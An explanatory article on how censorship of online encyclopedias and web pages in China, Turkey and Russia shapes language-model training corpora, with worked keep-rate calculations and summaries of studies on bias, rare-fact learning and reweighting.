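# How censorship of online encyclopedias and web text affects the quality of language models

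## Censored text and three ways it can harm a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, most of it from the web. By controlling part of what people can publish there, governments also affect what the models learn. The best-studied case is China. Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu, has no page on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests in Beijing that the Chinese army crushed in 1989. Yang and Roberts (2021) tried to create one for *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, but the site automatically returned an error. The same happened with an entry for Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders. The Chinese-language Wikipedia covers these events, but China's national firewall blocks it on the mainland.

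The error shows that the site will not accept the entry, but not who decided that. Yang and Roberts concede that without an internal list nobody can tell how many of Baidu Baike's missing pages are a direct result of government censorship. Whatever the reason, a model that learns Chinese only from Baidu Baike has no article on the protests in its training data, while one that learns from Chinese Wikipedia does. Whether the model without the article is worse depends on what one wants from it.

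### How a model learns from text

Developers start by assembling a corpus, which is simply the body of text they will train on. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training software compares the result with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have received a higher probability. Then it moves on to the next position, and so on through billions or trillions of examples. The quantity that training pushes down is the average penalty per token:

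$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the corpus, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token that the model gave a probability of 50%, and 4.6 for one that it gave a probability of 1%.

The model reaches the lowest possible average when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), which explains this for researchers outside the field, notes that patterns overrepresented in the training text therefore become overrepresented in the output, while rare ones stay rare. Censorship matters for the same reason. A page that a censor deleted adds no term to the sum, and nothing in the training process marks the gap, so the weights are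 fitted only to the pages that remain.

A language model learns facts from its training text rather than having them entered one by one. If "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" in that text, a model trained on it will produce "Paris" there, and for most practical purposes it has then learned the capital of France. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information.

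After pretraining, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward or penalise its replies according to human preferences. This stage, called post-training, largely shapes how a model answers, including which questions it declines. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of ignorance. A model may have learned a good deal about June 1989 in pretraining and then learned in post-training not to talk about it, as Chinese law in effect requires of chatbots on the mainland.

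Encyclopedias are attractive sources of pretraining text. According to Yang and Roberts, people who build language software commonly choose Wikipedia because it is very large, covers a wide range of topics and is free to reuse. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), which sells technology companies fast access to Wikipedia's text, calls it one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. Wikimedia Enterprise has a commercial interest in this claim, but its partners include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Wikipedia's more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages are hard to match.

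An encyclopedia contains far less text than the web. Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Common Crawl says its filtered text supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Its share of Dolma, a fully public corpus of three trillion tokens, is 85.3%, according to Barolo. The two sources also overlap. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that wikipedia.org is among the most frequent domains in the crawl. The exact mixture for the leading commercial models is unknown because their developers disclose little about it.

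Common Crawl covers the web unevenly, mostly for reasons unrelated to censorship. It leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) points out that the crawler prioritizes sites that many others link to, that its coverage is heavily weighted towards English, and that a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, block it from most or all of their pages. Developers then filter what is left in different ways. So the absence of a text from a corpus does not establish that a government removed it. A censored page may also still end up in a corpus, because a national firewall blocks readers inside the country but may leave the page available to crawlers elsewhere.

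### Removing text and adding it

Censorship here means blocking, deleting, altering or preventing text under pressure from a state or another authority. Prevention is the least visible of these. Much of it is self-censorship, in which people don't write something because they fear punishment or expect a moderator to remove it, so there is no censorship order and no deleted page to recover.

Sanitized text is the text that remains after censorship. The idea comes from *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), which also counts text that its own writers trimmed in advance as sanitized. Such text can be accurate in every line and still distort through what it omits, as when a guidebook entry gives the dimensions of Tiananmen Square but leaves out what happened there in 1989. A model that learns from enough of these entries may acquire what Ahmed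 and colleagues call censorship bias, meaning that its output becomes less likely to reflect views that a censor routinely prohibits and more likely to reflect views that the censor allows.

Governments that remove text usually also publish a lot of their own. Yang and Roberts group propaganda with blocking, deletion and induced self-censorship as ways a government affects large bodies of text. That grouping makes sense for studying who controls information, but for judging a model it is better to separate the text a government adds from the text it removes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these "twin powers": state coordination adds large amounts of the government's material to the training data, and censorship removes material that might have been critical. They call the added material state-coordinated media, meaning news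 text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack rival media.

State text gets into corpora easily. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) observes that it is free to read, plentiful and available in many languages, while many traditional publishers of high-quality text are making theirs harder to access. Other sites and ordinary users also repeat official phrasing, so a developer who excludes every government website will still collect some of it.

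Deleting criticism and adding praise have partly the same effect on a model. Suppose a corpus has ten pages that criticise a policy and ten that praise it. If a censor deletes nine of the critical pages, one is left against ten that praise the policy. If the government instead publishes ninety more pages of praise, the corpus has ten against a hundred. The ratio is one to ten either way, so a program that learned only from frequencies would lean equally far towards praise. Real models are not simple counters, but the direction should hold. Deletion, however, also removes most of the names, dates and casualty figures in the critical pages, whereas adding praise leaves them in the corpus, where a model can in principle learn from them.

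Adding text can therefore bias a model without leaving gaps in its knowledge, whereas removing text can cause both bias and gaps. An official who rewrites a paragraph both removes and adds text, and Baidu Baike's rule that entries on sensitive subjects may cite only government outlets has much the same effect.

Much of the evidence concerns addition, which is easier to study than deletion. Researchers can collect state articles, search a corpus for their wording, and train a small model on them to see what changes. They can't collect the pages that people were afraid to write. To study what deletion does to a model, they have to find a substitute for the missing text, such as an uncensored encyclopedia in the same language, and argue that it resembles what the censored one would otherwise have contained. Results about state-coordinated media are therefore good evidence that control of the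 press can affect a model through its training text, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks any particular fact.

### Missing facts, slanted associations and lower general ability

The simplest harm is that the model never learns a fact. If every text that named Wu'erkaixi were removed from a corpus, a model trained on it would have nothing to draw on when a user asked who he was. The model would still compute a probability for each possible next token and produce one, so it may reply with a fluent but invented biography instead of saying that it doesn't know. Barolo warns of this kind of confident fabrication wherever the training text is sparse, whatever the cause.

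A model may still learn a fact that censors have removed in one language. Most large models train on many languages, and a fact that Chinese censors have removed from the mainland web may appear thousands of times in English. A real gap is most likely for small matters that only local people would have written about, such as a provincial strike or the name of a minor official.

Slanted associations are a different problem, in which the model has the word and perhaps all the relevant facts but connects them with the wrong things. Word embeddings show this most clearly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program learns it from the words that appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "purse" ends up close to "handbag" and far from "airplane". Yang and Roberts illustrate the problem with the word "democracy" and its closeness to "stability"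 or "chaos". If the writers of a corpus mostly discuss democracy in connection with riots and deadlock, its embedding will be closer to that of "chaos", and software that uses these embeddings may treat a neutral headline about an election as bad news. Current models recompute a word's numbers from the surrounding sentence instead of keeping one fixed list, but they still learn associations from which words appear together.

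Such a model can be slanted without making any false statements, so slant is easier to demonstrate by comparing answers than from one answer. Ahmed and colleagues print two ChatGPT replies to the same request for information about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China. One request was in Simplified characters, the script of the mainland, and the other in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Simplified reply describes farming, music and festivals and ends with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han Chinese. The Traditional reply describes surveillance, camps and genocide. One pair cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that information missing from a reply is not necessarily missing from the model, because the same product supplied it when the request was in Traditional characters.

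Lower general ability means that the model gets worse at tasks with no political content, such as summarising a Chinese article about bridge construction or following a long argument. Models tend to improve with more training text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their performance tends to decline in languages that are less represented in it. Censorship could cause a similar shortage if it discouraged writing on all subjects. When a state blocks an entire encyclopedia, the volunteers who give up include people who would have written about fungi and tax law, so those articles go unwritten along with the ones on dissidents. Any harm to general ability would have to come from losing good text in bulk, since deleting a few thousand political pages from a corpus of billions should have no such effect.

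A model can have any one of these harms without the others. If its training corpus is missing every mention of one protest, its associations with the word "protest" may be unchanged, since the corpus still mentions thousands of other protests. A model trained on a large amount of state news added to an otherwise intact corpus may give the correct date of every election in Taiwan and still describe elections as a source of disorder. A model for a language with little web text may write clumsily on all subjects even though none of the text was censored.

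The same choice of training text can lessen one of these harms and worsen another. Baidu Baike is many times larger than Chinese Wikipedia, so a developer who picks it for its size may get a model that handles everyday Chinese better but questions about June 1989 worse. In arguments about censorship and AI, "quality" can therefore mean either a score on a language test or whether the model answers a student's questions about recent history truthfully. A good score in mathematics doesn't show whether the model's training text included the name Wu'erkaixi, or what the model associates with the word "election".

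## Find out how the text went missing

A text about a sensitive event can go missing at several points before a developer collects it. A person may decide not to write it. A website may refuse to publish it, or publish it and delete it later. Or a government may block the whole site, which leaves the existing pages in place but drives away readers who might have written more. These losses leave different kinds of evidence, and some leave almost none.

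The Chinese encyclopedias are the best place to study how text goes missing, because Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike cover much the same subjects in the same language under very different rules. Researchers can compare the two encyclopedias' articles on the same subject, and they can also compare Wikipedia before and after each time it was blocked.

### Text that nobody writes

In April 2022 a court in Brest, Belarus, sentenced Pavel Pernikaŭ to two years in prison for three edits to Wikipedia. Those edits are on record, but a crawler can't find anything that other Belarusian editors decided not to write after hearing of the sentence. Readers can get into trouble too. In October 2020 police in the Chinese city of Zhoushan gave a man a formal warning for using circumvention software to look things up on Wikipedia.

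The signs of self-censorship are indirect. Researchers can count a site's edits and active authors before and after an arrest, a new law or a block, and check whether writing on sensitive subjects fell more than writing on a neutral subject such as football. They can also look for subjects that people abroad cover at length in the same language but people at home rarely write about. Neither method is conclusive, since people also stop writing when they lose interest or a site goes out of fashion, but a sudden fall on a known date is much more convincing than a slow decline.

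### What Baidu Baike lets through

On Chinese Wikipedia, a new edit appears immediately, and if another user undoes it, everyone can see that. *Harnessing the Power of Collaborative Filtering* (Liao, 2015) describes a different process at Baidu Baike, where paid staff check edits before they appear and other users cannot follow the process. The site's basic rules require contributors to "subordinate completely to the unified management of Baidu Baike". About 100 trusted users selected by Baidu can normally publish without this check through a "green channel", but the company appraises their work under a system of rewards and penalties. On Chinese Wikipedia, users elect those who hold extra powers in open discussion.

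Whether a site checks text before or after publishing it affects what a corpus contains. If a site publishes first and deletes later, a crawler that visits in between will keep a copy. Baidu's reviewers check passages before publication, so the ones they reject are never public for a crawler to copy.

Baidu Baike has two further rules that discourage writing about sensitive subjects. According to Yang and Roberts, its editors must register under their real names, whereas Wikipedia's can stay anonymous. An editor who tries to add a paragraph about a jailed lawyer therefore puts their name to it, even if reviewers reject it. Editors may also cite only government outlets, such as *Xinhua* and the *People's Daily*, on pages about national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military. If no state outlet has reported an event, there is no acceptable source for it on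 these pages, and a reviewer can reject an accurate sentence without judging its politics.

Outsiders can't see the rejected edits, so they look for what is missing from the published encyclopedia. For *Who's the Boss?*, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used a script to look up 5,143 keywords on Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and a third encyclopedia, Hudong. The keywords included popular subjects and ones known to be sensitive, such as terms that the social network Sina Weibo had blocked from its search. Baidu Baike had a matching article for 3,600 of them.

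The other 30% is not a rate of censorship, because the sample deliberately included sensitive terms, the script could miss an article under a different title, and Chinese Wikipedia has many contributors in Taiwan, who write about things that interest few people on the mainland. A missing article is better evidence of censorship when the subject is plainly important and the Wikipedia article about it is long.

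An unusually short article can also be a sign of censorship. When Citizen Lab measured the entries on Ai Weiwei, an artist and government critic, Chinese Wikipedia's had more than 20,000 characters and Baidu Baike's had about 2,000. Baidu Baike's articles were usually longer in this sample, with a median of 9,029 characters against 4,207, so its short entry on Ai stands out. The nickname "God Ai" led to the Ai Weiwei article on Wikipedia but not on the other two sites. That could be an oversight, and only many such cases would suggest a policy.

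Locked pages are weaker evidence of censorship, because Chinese Wikipedia also locks pages, mostly to stop vandals. At the time, its locked pages included the entry on Goldbach's conjecture, a problem in number theory. Chinese Wikipedia makes its list of locked pages public, but Citizen Lab could find no such list for the two mainland sites. Error messages are the most direct sign because they include a reason. Hudong told people who tried to edit certain pages that the topic contained "inappropriate content", or that they could not edit "sensitive entries".

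Chinese law holds websites responsible for what their users post and leaves the limits vague. Any of these signs could therefore mean that an official banned the subject, that the company banned it to be safe, or that volunteer editors chose to avoid it.

Deletion after publication is easier to prove. If an archived copy of a page has a paragraph that the live page lacks, someone removed it. The site's edit history may show when, but the reason is usually a guess.

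### The blocks of 2005, 2015 and 2019

China first blocked Wikipedia for a few weeks in 2004. Another block began in October 2005 and lasted about a year. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) used this longer block as a natural experiment. The firewall cut off contributors in mainland China, but those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still read and edit as before. Because they had no part in the decision to block the site, any sudden change in how much they wrote was probably caused by the loss of the mainland contributors.

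Zhang and Zhu found that contributors who still had access cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. The standard account of public goods gave economists some reason to expect an increase, because people in a smaller group have less room to leave the work to others. Their explanation is that people enjoy writing for and alongside others, and enjoy it less when many of the others have left.

A rough calculation shows how much this could add to the damage. Let $m$ be the share of the text that mainland users wrote before a block, and suppose that everyone else then cuts back by the same 42.8%. The share of the former output that remains is

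$$(1-m)\times(1-0.428)$$

If we assume that mainland users had written a third of the text, output would fall to about 38% of its old level, compared with 67% without the social effect. An average over contributors may not match the fall in the amount of text, because a few people write most of any Wikipedia. Still, counting only the contributors behind the firewall will probably underestimate the loss.

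Zhang and Zhu's figure compares the same people before and after the block, so something else could have discouraged them that autumn. In *Shocking the Crowd*, Zhang, Livneh and colleagues (2017) studied the same block by comparing articles that lost a large share of their editors to the firewall with articles that lost few. Activity dropped on the articles that lost editors, and dropped further where the loss was greater. Some of this drop may just be the absence of the blocked editors' own work, so it doesn't cleanly confirm the 42.8%. They also found that fewer people did more of the remaining work and that editors had less conflict with each other. Less conflict may be good, but it can also mean that nobody is left to dispute a doubtful sentence.

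The site recovered quickly when China briefly lifted the block in November 2006. Andrew Lih, a media researcher, counted more than 1,200 new accounts a day over the first four days, compared with 300 to 400 before, and 75% more new articles in one week than in the previous week. Within days, people reported a new block.

From 2008 China mostly left Chinese Wikipedia open and blocked individual pages, such as those on the 1989 protests. Web traffic was normally unencrypted then, so the firewall could see which page a reader requested. HTTPS encrypts that traffic, so a censor sees only which site someone visits. Wikipedia made HTTPS compulsory in June 2015. Since then a government has had to block every article or none, as Harvard Magazine's *Wikipedia’s Fight Against Censorship* explains, and most governments have left the whole site open.

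On 19 May 2015, shortly before the switch to compulsory encryption, China blocked the entire Chinese edition of Wikipedia. Hourly page views fell by more than a third, from 664,694 between two and three that afternoon to 421,663 between four and five. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate by Pan and Roberts, based on this drop, that the block reduced the site's traffic by around 3 million views a day.

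Those readers had often been looking at pages that weren't political. The pages that lost the most views included those on the American suffragist Susan B. Anthony and the traditional custom of ghost marriage, because Wikipedia's front page happened to link to them that day. In 2013, before encryption was compulsory, the researchers Collin Anderson and Nima Nazeri tested 800,000 articles on Persian Wikipedia and found that Iran was blocking 963 of them, about 0.12%. Blocking a few pages like this mainly affects what people read about dissidents and religious minorities, while blocking the whole site takes away readers and possible authors for every subject.

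In April 2019 China extended the block to all other languages, as OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, showed in *China is now blocking all language editions of Wikipedia*. A browser must ask a directory service for a site's numerical address before it can open the site. Researchers outside China sent such requests to a Chinese address where no directory service was running, so they should have received no reply. Requests for Wikipedia's domains got replies anyway, which meant that something along the route was inserting false ones. Requests for "doesnotexist.wikipedia.org" also got replies, which suggests that the firewall was matching the name rather than using a list of real sites.

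In the other test, run inside China, the researchers contacted an unrelated server but named Wikipedia as the site they wanted, and the connection broke off. When they contacted Wikipedia's own server and named the unrelated site, the connection went through. This is very strong evidence of a block, because a failure caused by a broken server or a damaged cable would not depend on the name in the request.

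Developers abroad can still download the whole Chinese edition of Wikipedia, but it lacks the text that mainland contributors would have added without the blocks. Mainland users can read Wikipedia through a VPN (software that hides where a user is), but they need a special exemption to edit it, because Wikipedia generally refuses VPN edits to keep out spammers. In 2019 the block was extended to other languages, so a historian in Wuhan could no longer easily correct the English or Japanese article about the city.

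### From a smaller encyclopedia to a censored corpus

Baidu launched its censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, on 20 April 2006, halfway through the long block. Liao estimates that it passed Chinese Wikipedia in number of articles within about three days. In September 2012 it had over 5.3 million entries, compared with around 527,000 in Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts report that by 2019 Baidu Baike claimed 16 million, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Chinese Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2012.

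Baidu Baike is 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts observed in 2021 that researchers working on the most advanced Chinese language models were increasingly using Baidu Baike, "perhaps because of the size difference", and that word embeddings learned from it did better on certain tasks. Blocking Wikipedia can therefore change what models learn without removing a page from any corpus. The block slows Wikipedia's growth and gives its readers and writers a reason to go to the censored encyclopedia, which then looks like the better source, even to developers with no interest in politics.

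It is less certain how much of the size gap the blocks caused. Citizen Lab thought Baidu Baike might owe its success more to Baidu being the country's main search engine, which could send readers to its own encyclopedia. The speed of the launch also suggests that displaced Wikipedia volunteers did not build Baidu Baike alone, since they could hardly have written so many articles in three days. Chinese Wikipedia would quite possibly be the smaller of the two even if China had never blocked it, though probably not by a factor of 16. The 42.8% figure is evidence that blocking made Chinese Wikipedia smaller, but not that blocking alone made Baidu Baike so large.

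The two collections are also less separate than their rules suggest. Critics have accused Baidu Baike of copying Wikipedia articles without credit, and Citizen Lab repeats the accusation without measuring how often it happened. Where it did happen, developers who used Baidu Baike got text written by Wikipedia volunteers, minus whatever the reviewers removed.

### Blocks and court orders in other countries

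Turkey blocked every language edition of Wikipedia on 29 April 2017, after demanding changes to what the site said about Turkey and terrorist groups. The disputed text included an English article on state-sponsored terrorism, but Turkish Wikipedia must have lost the most readers, because 90% of its page views had come from inside the country. Mainland China, by comparison, supplied a little over a third of Chinese Wikipedia's views just before the 2015 block. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled the block unconstitutional in December 2019, and access returned on 15 January 2020 and continues in 2026. Turkish Wikipedia had about 701,000 articles in September 2026. Its volunteers have had more than six years to catch up, so a corpus collected now should show much less of the damage than one from 2019.

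Russia has not blocked Wikipedia, but it may be about to. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, has demanded that Wikipedia remove entries on subjects like the occupation of Bucha and the bombing of Mariupol, and Russian courts have imposed fines. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, appears to have ignored every demand and refused to pay, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”*. Readers and crawlers can therefore still access the pages. Officials have also promoted domestic alternatives, including an edited copy of Russian Wikipedia, but these have not replaced the original.

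On 19 November 2026 Russia's Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could be declared an "undesirable organisation". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) reports that the authorities would then block the foundation's websites, and that Russians who volunteer for it could face prosecution even if they live abroad. Kolomychenko adds that donating money or sharing a link could become an offence. Russian Wikipedia has more than 2 million articles but an active core of only about 17,000 people.

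Kolomychenko thinks the Kremlin has held back because a block would stop anyone in Russia from editing Wikipedia. Russians would still read it through VPNs, but the state could no longer shape the entries. Early in the war, users noticed many edits from Russian state agencies' internet addresses. If Kolomychenko is right, a block might even remove some of the government's text from Russian Wikipedia, but it would also remove the work of ordinary Russian volunteers. And the threat of prosecution would affect people whom China's firewall did not in 2005. The 42.8% might therefore be a low estimate for contributors abroad, though the two situations differ in too many ways to predict a figure.

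On 28 August 2026, Wikipedia was unreachable from much of Russia for eight hours. OONI's measurements briefly showed anomalies in 100% of tests of the Russian edition and 75% of tests of the English one, according to The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026). The site still worked through VPNs, which suggests interference or a fault within Russian networks rather than a problem at Wikipedia. The outage may have been a rehearsal for a block, but Roskomnadzor did not comment, and nobody has shown that it was deliberate.

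Unlike a firewall, a court order can remove a page for everyone. In July 2024 the news agency Asian News International sued the Wikimedia Foundation in Delhi over a description of the agency as a propaganda tool for the Indian government. That October, the foundation took down an English Wikipedia article about the lawsuit on the order of the Delhi High Court. India's Supreme Court overturned the order in 2025. While the order was in force, a crawler running anywhere in the world would have missed the article. This sort of gap is easy to confirm because the ruling is public and dated, so one can check for the page in crawls from before and after it. The gap is also tiny, because it affects only one of Wikipedia's millions of articles.

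Governments may block a site for reasons unrelated to its content. In April 2026 Indonesia announced that it would block Wikipedia within seven working days because the Wikimedia Foundation had not registered as an online service provider. It dropped the plan when the foundation agreed to register. If the block had gone ahead, it would have affected Indonesian readers and writers in much the same way as a political block.

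### Old Chinese web pages that have disappeared

Encyclopedias keep records, but much of the early Chinese web has vanished without any. In May 2024 the Chinese blogger He Jiayan searched Baidu for Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, and limited the results to the years from 1998 to 2005. The search returned almost nothing, even though Ma started the company and became famous in those years. The official number of websites in China fell from about 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023.

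The evidence doesn't show that censorship caused all of this loss. An empty search result may only mean that Baidu no longer lists a page that still exists. Old sites also close for other reasons. Tianya, once one of the country's largest forums, went offline in 2023 with unpaid bills, and many people who used to write on forums and blogs moved to apps such as WeChat, where crawlers can collect very little. Jack Ma's early career was not a forbidden subject, either. Censorship probably still plays a part, because a company that is legally responsible for everything on its servers has good reason to delete twenty years of old posts, including harmless ones such as recipes, instead of paying people to check them.

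Some of the lost pages survive in archives. Common Crawl has been collecting since 2008, so a page that was online in 2010 and gone by 2020 may still be in an early crawl, and a developer who uses only recent crawls will miss it. Pages that disappeared before 2008 are harder to recover. The early crawls can also help distinguish censorship from ordinary decay. A researcher can take pages of the same age from the same site, some about sensitive subjects and some about cooking or football, and check how many of each are still online. If both kinds have disappeared at the same rate, the site probably closed or cleared out its archive. If far more of the sensitive ones are gone, somebody was choosing which pages to remove.

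## Work out what the missing text should change

The keep rate is the share of texts of a given kind that survives censorship, including self-censorship, and reaches the corpus. Suppose that half of the people who would criticise a policy still do so, that reviewers accept 40% of what they write, and that a quarter of the accepted text is still online when a crawler arrives. The keep rate for criticism is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any country, but the calculation still helps predict which way a model should change and which harms should occur together.

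### The balance of views

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of texts on topic $x$ that would take view $y$ if there were no censorship, and let $k(x,y)$ be the keep rate for those texts. The share of view $y$ in the corpus is then

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,k(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,k(x,y')}$$

The top of the fraction is the surviving texts with view $y$, and the bottom is the surviving texts with any view. If we divide the share of one view, $a$, by the share of another, $b$, the bottom cancels:

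$$\frac{q(a \mid x)}{q(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} \times \frac{k(x,a)}{k(x,b)}$$

So the odds between two views in the corpus are the original odds times the ratio of their keep rates.

Here is an invented example. Without censorship, people would write 1,000 texts about a protest, 600 criticising the government and 400 favouring it. Censorship leaves 5% of the critical texts and 90% of the favourable ones. A developer then adds 200 uncensored texts from abroad, with the same 60:40 split as the original 1,000.

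| | Critical | Favourable | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without censorship | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After censorship | 30 | 360 | 7.7% |
| With 200 texts from abroad | 150 | 440 | 25% |

Favourable texts are 18 times as likely to survive as critical ones, so the odds that a text is critical fall from 3:2 to 1:12. The foreign texts help a lot, adding 120 critical texts to the 30 that survived at home, but the critical share is still well under half of what it was.

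Losses that affect both views equally don't change the balance between them. If the crawler also misses 60% of all pages, whatever they contain, the critical share is still 7.7%. If a censor deletes 95% of everything about the protest, including praise, the split stays at 60:40, but only 50 texts are left. Slant therefore depends on the ratio of the keep rates, but lower rates lose more facts even when they are the same for both views.

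The formula counts texts, but a model learns from tokens. If the surviving critical texts are half as long as the favourable ones, criticism makes up only 4% of the tokens on the topic.

### From the corpus to the answers

We can reasonably expect a model's answers to lean the same way as its corpus, but not to match the percentages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the two for three families of open models. They scored the documents on each policy issue from −1 (every document with a stance opposes the policy) to +1 (every one supports it), and scored the models' answers on a similar scale. Across eight issues, the correlation between the two scores was 0.88. On the −1 to +1 scale, support for criticism in the invented example falls from +0.20 to −0.85, and the foreign texts raise it to −0.49. The correlation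 doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers, but most of the models already showed it before post-training.

A language model may not favour the true account when that account is rare. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models trained on mathematics problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random and as common as the right solutions, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right ones 59% of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, the models had no preference for the truth and favoured whichever solution was more common. With 60% false solutions, they preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and with 80% they preferred it in 90%. An official account that thousands of sites repeat is more like the single false rule than like random errors. The models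 were tiny and the problems simple, though, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a model will favour the truth.

A model's answers may also be more lopsided than its corpus. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that earlier studies found that models' probabilities were much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is. A view expressed in 25% of the corpus may therefore appear in far fewer than 25% of the model's answers.

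### When a fact becomes too rare to learn

Suppose that 20 of the 600 critical texts give the number of people killed, and none of the favourable ones do. At a keep rate of 5%, one of the 20 survives on average. The chance that none does is

$$(1-k)^n = 0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

This treats each deletion as independent. A censor who searches for the number itself will delete all 20 together, so the real chance of losing the fact is probably higher.

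A single surviving mention may not be enough for a model to learn a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% with about ten such documents to above 55% with about 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, so keeping only 5% of the documents would lower accuracy by about 13 points. People did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. When the researchers retrained a model without the documents relevant to certain questions, it did worse on those questions.

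Newer models know much more, but frequency still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and scored how many were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, the score fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the model's size, $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If censorship cuts $S$ to 5% of its former value, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.83, and a score of 0.50 falls to 0.35. The damage is largest for topics that the model knew only moderately well. The largest model they tested scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The number of works is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training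 text, and the formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained.

For a single fact, the change may be more sudden. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographical details when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them at 40%. At 20%, it still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 200 times. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for common patterns first because that reduces the average loss most.

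In a further experiment, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. By the same rule, a model would have to be about 13 times larger to make up for a keep rate of 5%. A small model may therefore fail to learn a fact that a large one learns from the same censored corpus. Smith and colleagues' curve is probably smooth because it averages over many facts, each of which must appear with a different minimum frequency to be learned.

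Gaps like these also lead to invented answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for models that have only been pretrained, based on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Censorship that cuts a fact's mentions from 20 to one adds that fact to the group.

### Why reweighting cannot bring back what is gone

A developer who knows the keep rates can correct the balance of views by giving more weight to the texts that censors usually remove. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) sets out the standard method, which gives each surviving text a weight equal to the overall keep rate divided by the keep rate for that kind of text. In the invented example, the overall rate is 39%, so each critical text gets a weight of 0.39/0.05 = 7.8 and each favourable text gets 0.39/0.90 = 0.43. The 30 critical texts then count as 234 and the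 360 favourable ones as 156, which restores the original 60:40 ratio.

The method works only if every kind of text has some chance of surviving. If the keep rate for one kind is zero, its weight would be 0.39 divided by zero, and there is no text to weight. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which deals with the same problem in drug research, concludes that recovery then needs assumptions or evidence from outside the collection. For a censored corpus, that means finding uncensored text.

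Very low keep rates also make the correction unreliable. At 0.5%, about three of the 600 critical texts would survive, and each would be counted 200 times. If only one survived, the corrected critical share would be 33%, and if five did, it would be 71%. The developer also has to guess the rates. A developer who guessed 10% when the true rate was 5% would get a critical share of 43% instead of 60%.

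Reweighting also relies on the surviving critical texts being typical of the deleted ones, which is unlikely because censors delete some criticisms more than others. The 30 surviving texts may complain about closed roads and rude officials, while the texts about shootings are gone. Reweighting would then make the corpus more critical, but mainly by giving more weight to minor complaints.

Repeating a fact works better if at least one text containing it survives. Gu and colleagues added short restatements of real Wikipedia biographies to their training mixture, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts. But the developer has to know which facts are at risk.

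### What a model can recover from other text

The example counted each foreign text as much as a domestic one. That is reasonable if the foreign texts are in the same language and script, but probably gives them far too much weight if they are in English. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to bilingual training text and controlled how often each one appeared in each language. Seeing a fact in the other language was worth between 0.9% and 5.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. The highest figure came from the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters.

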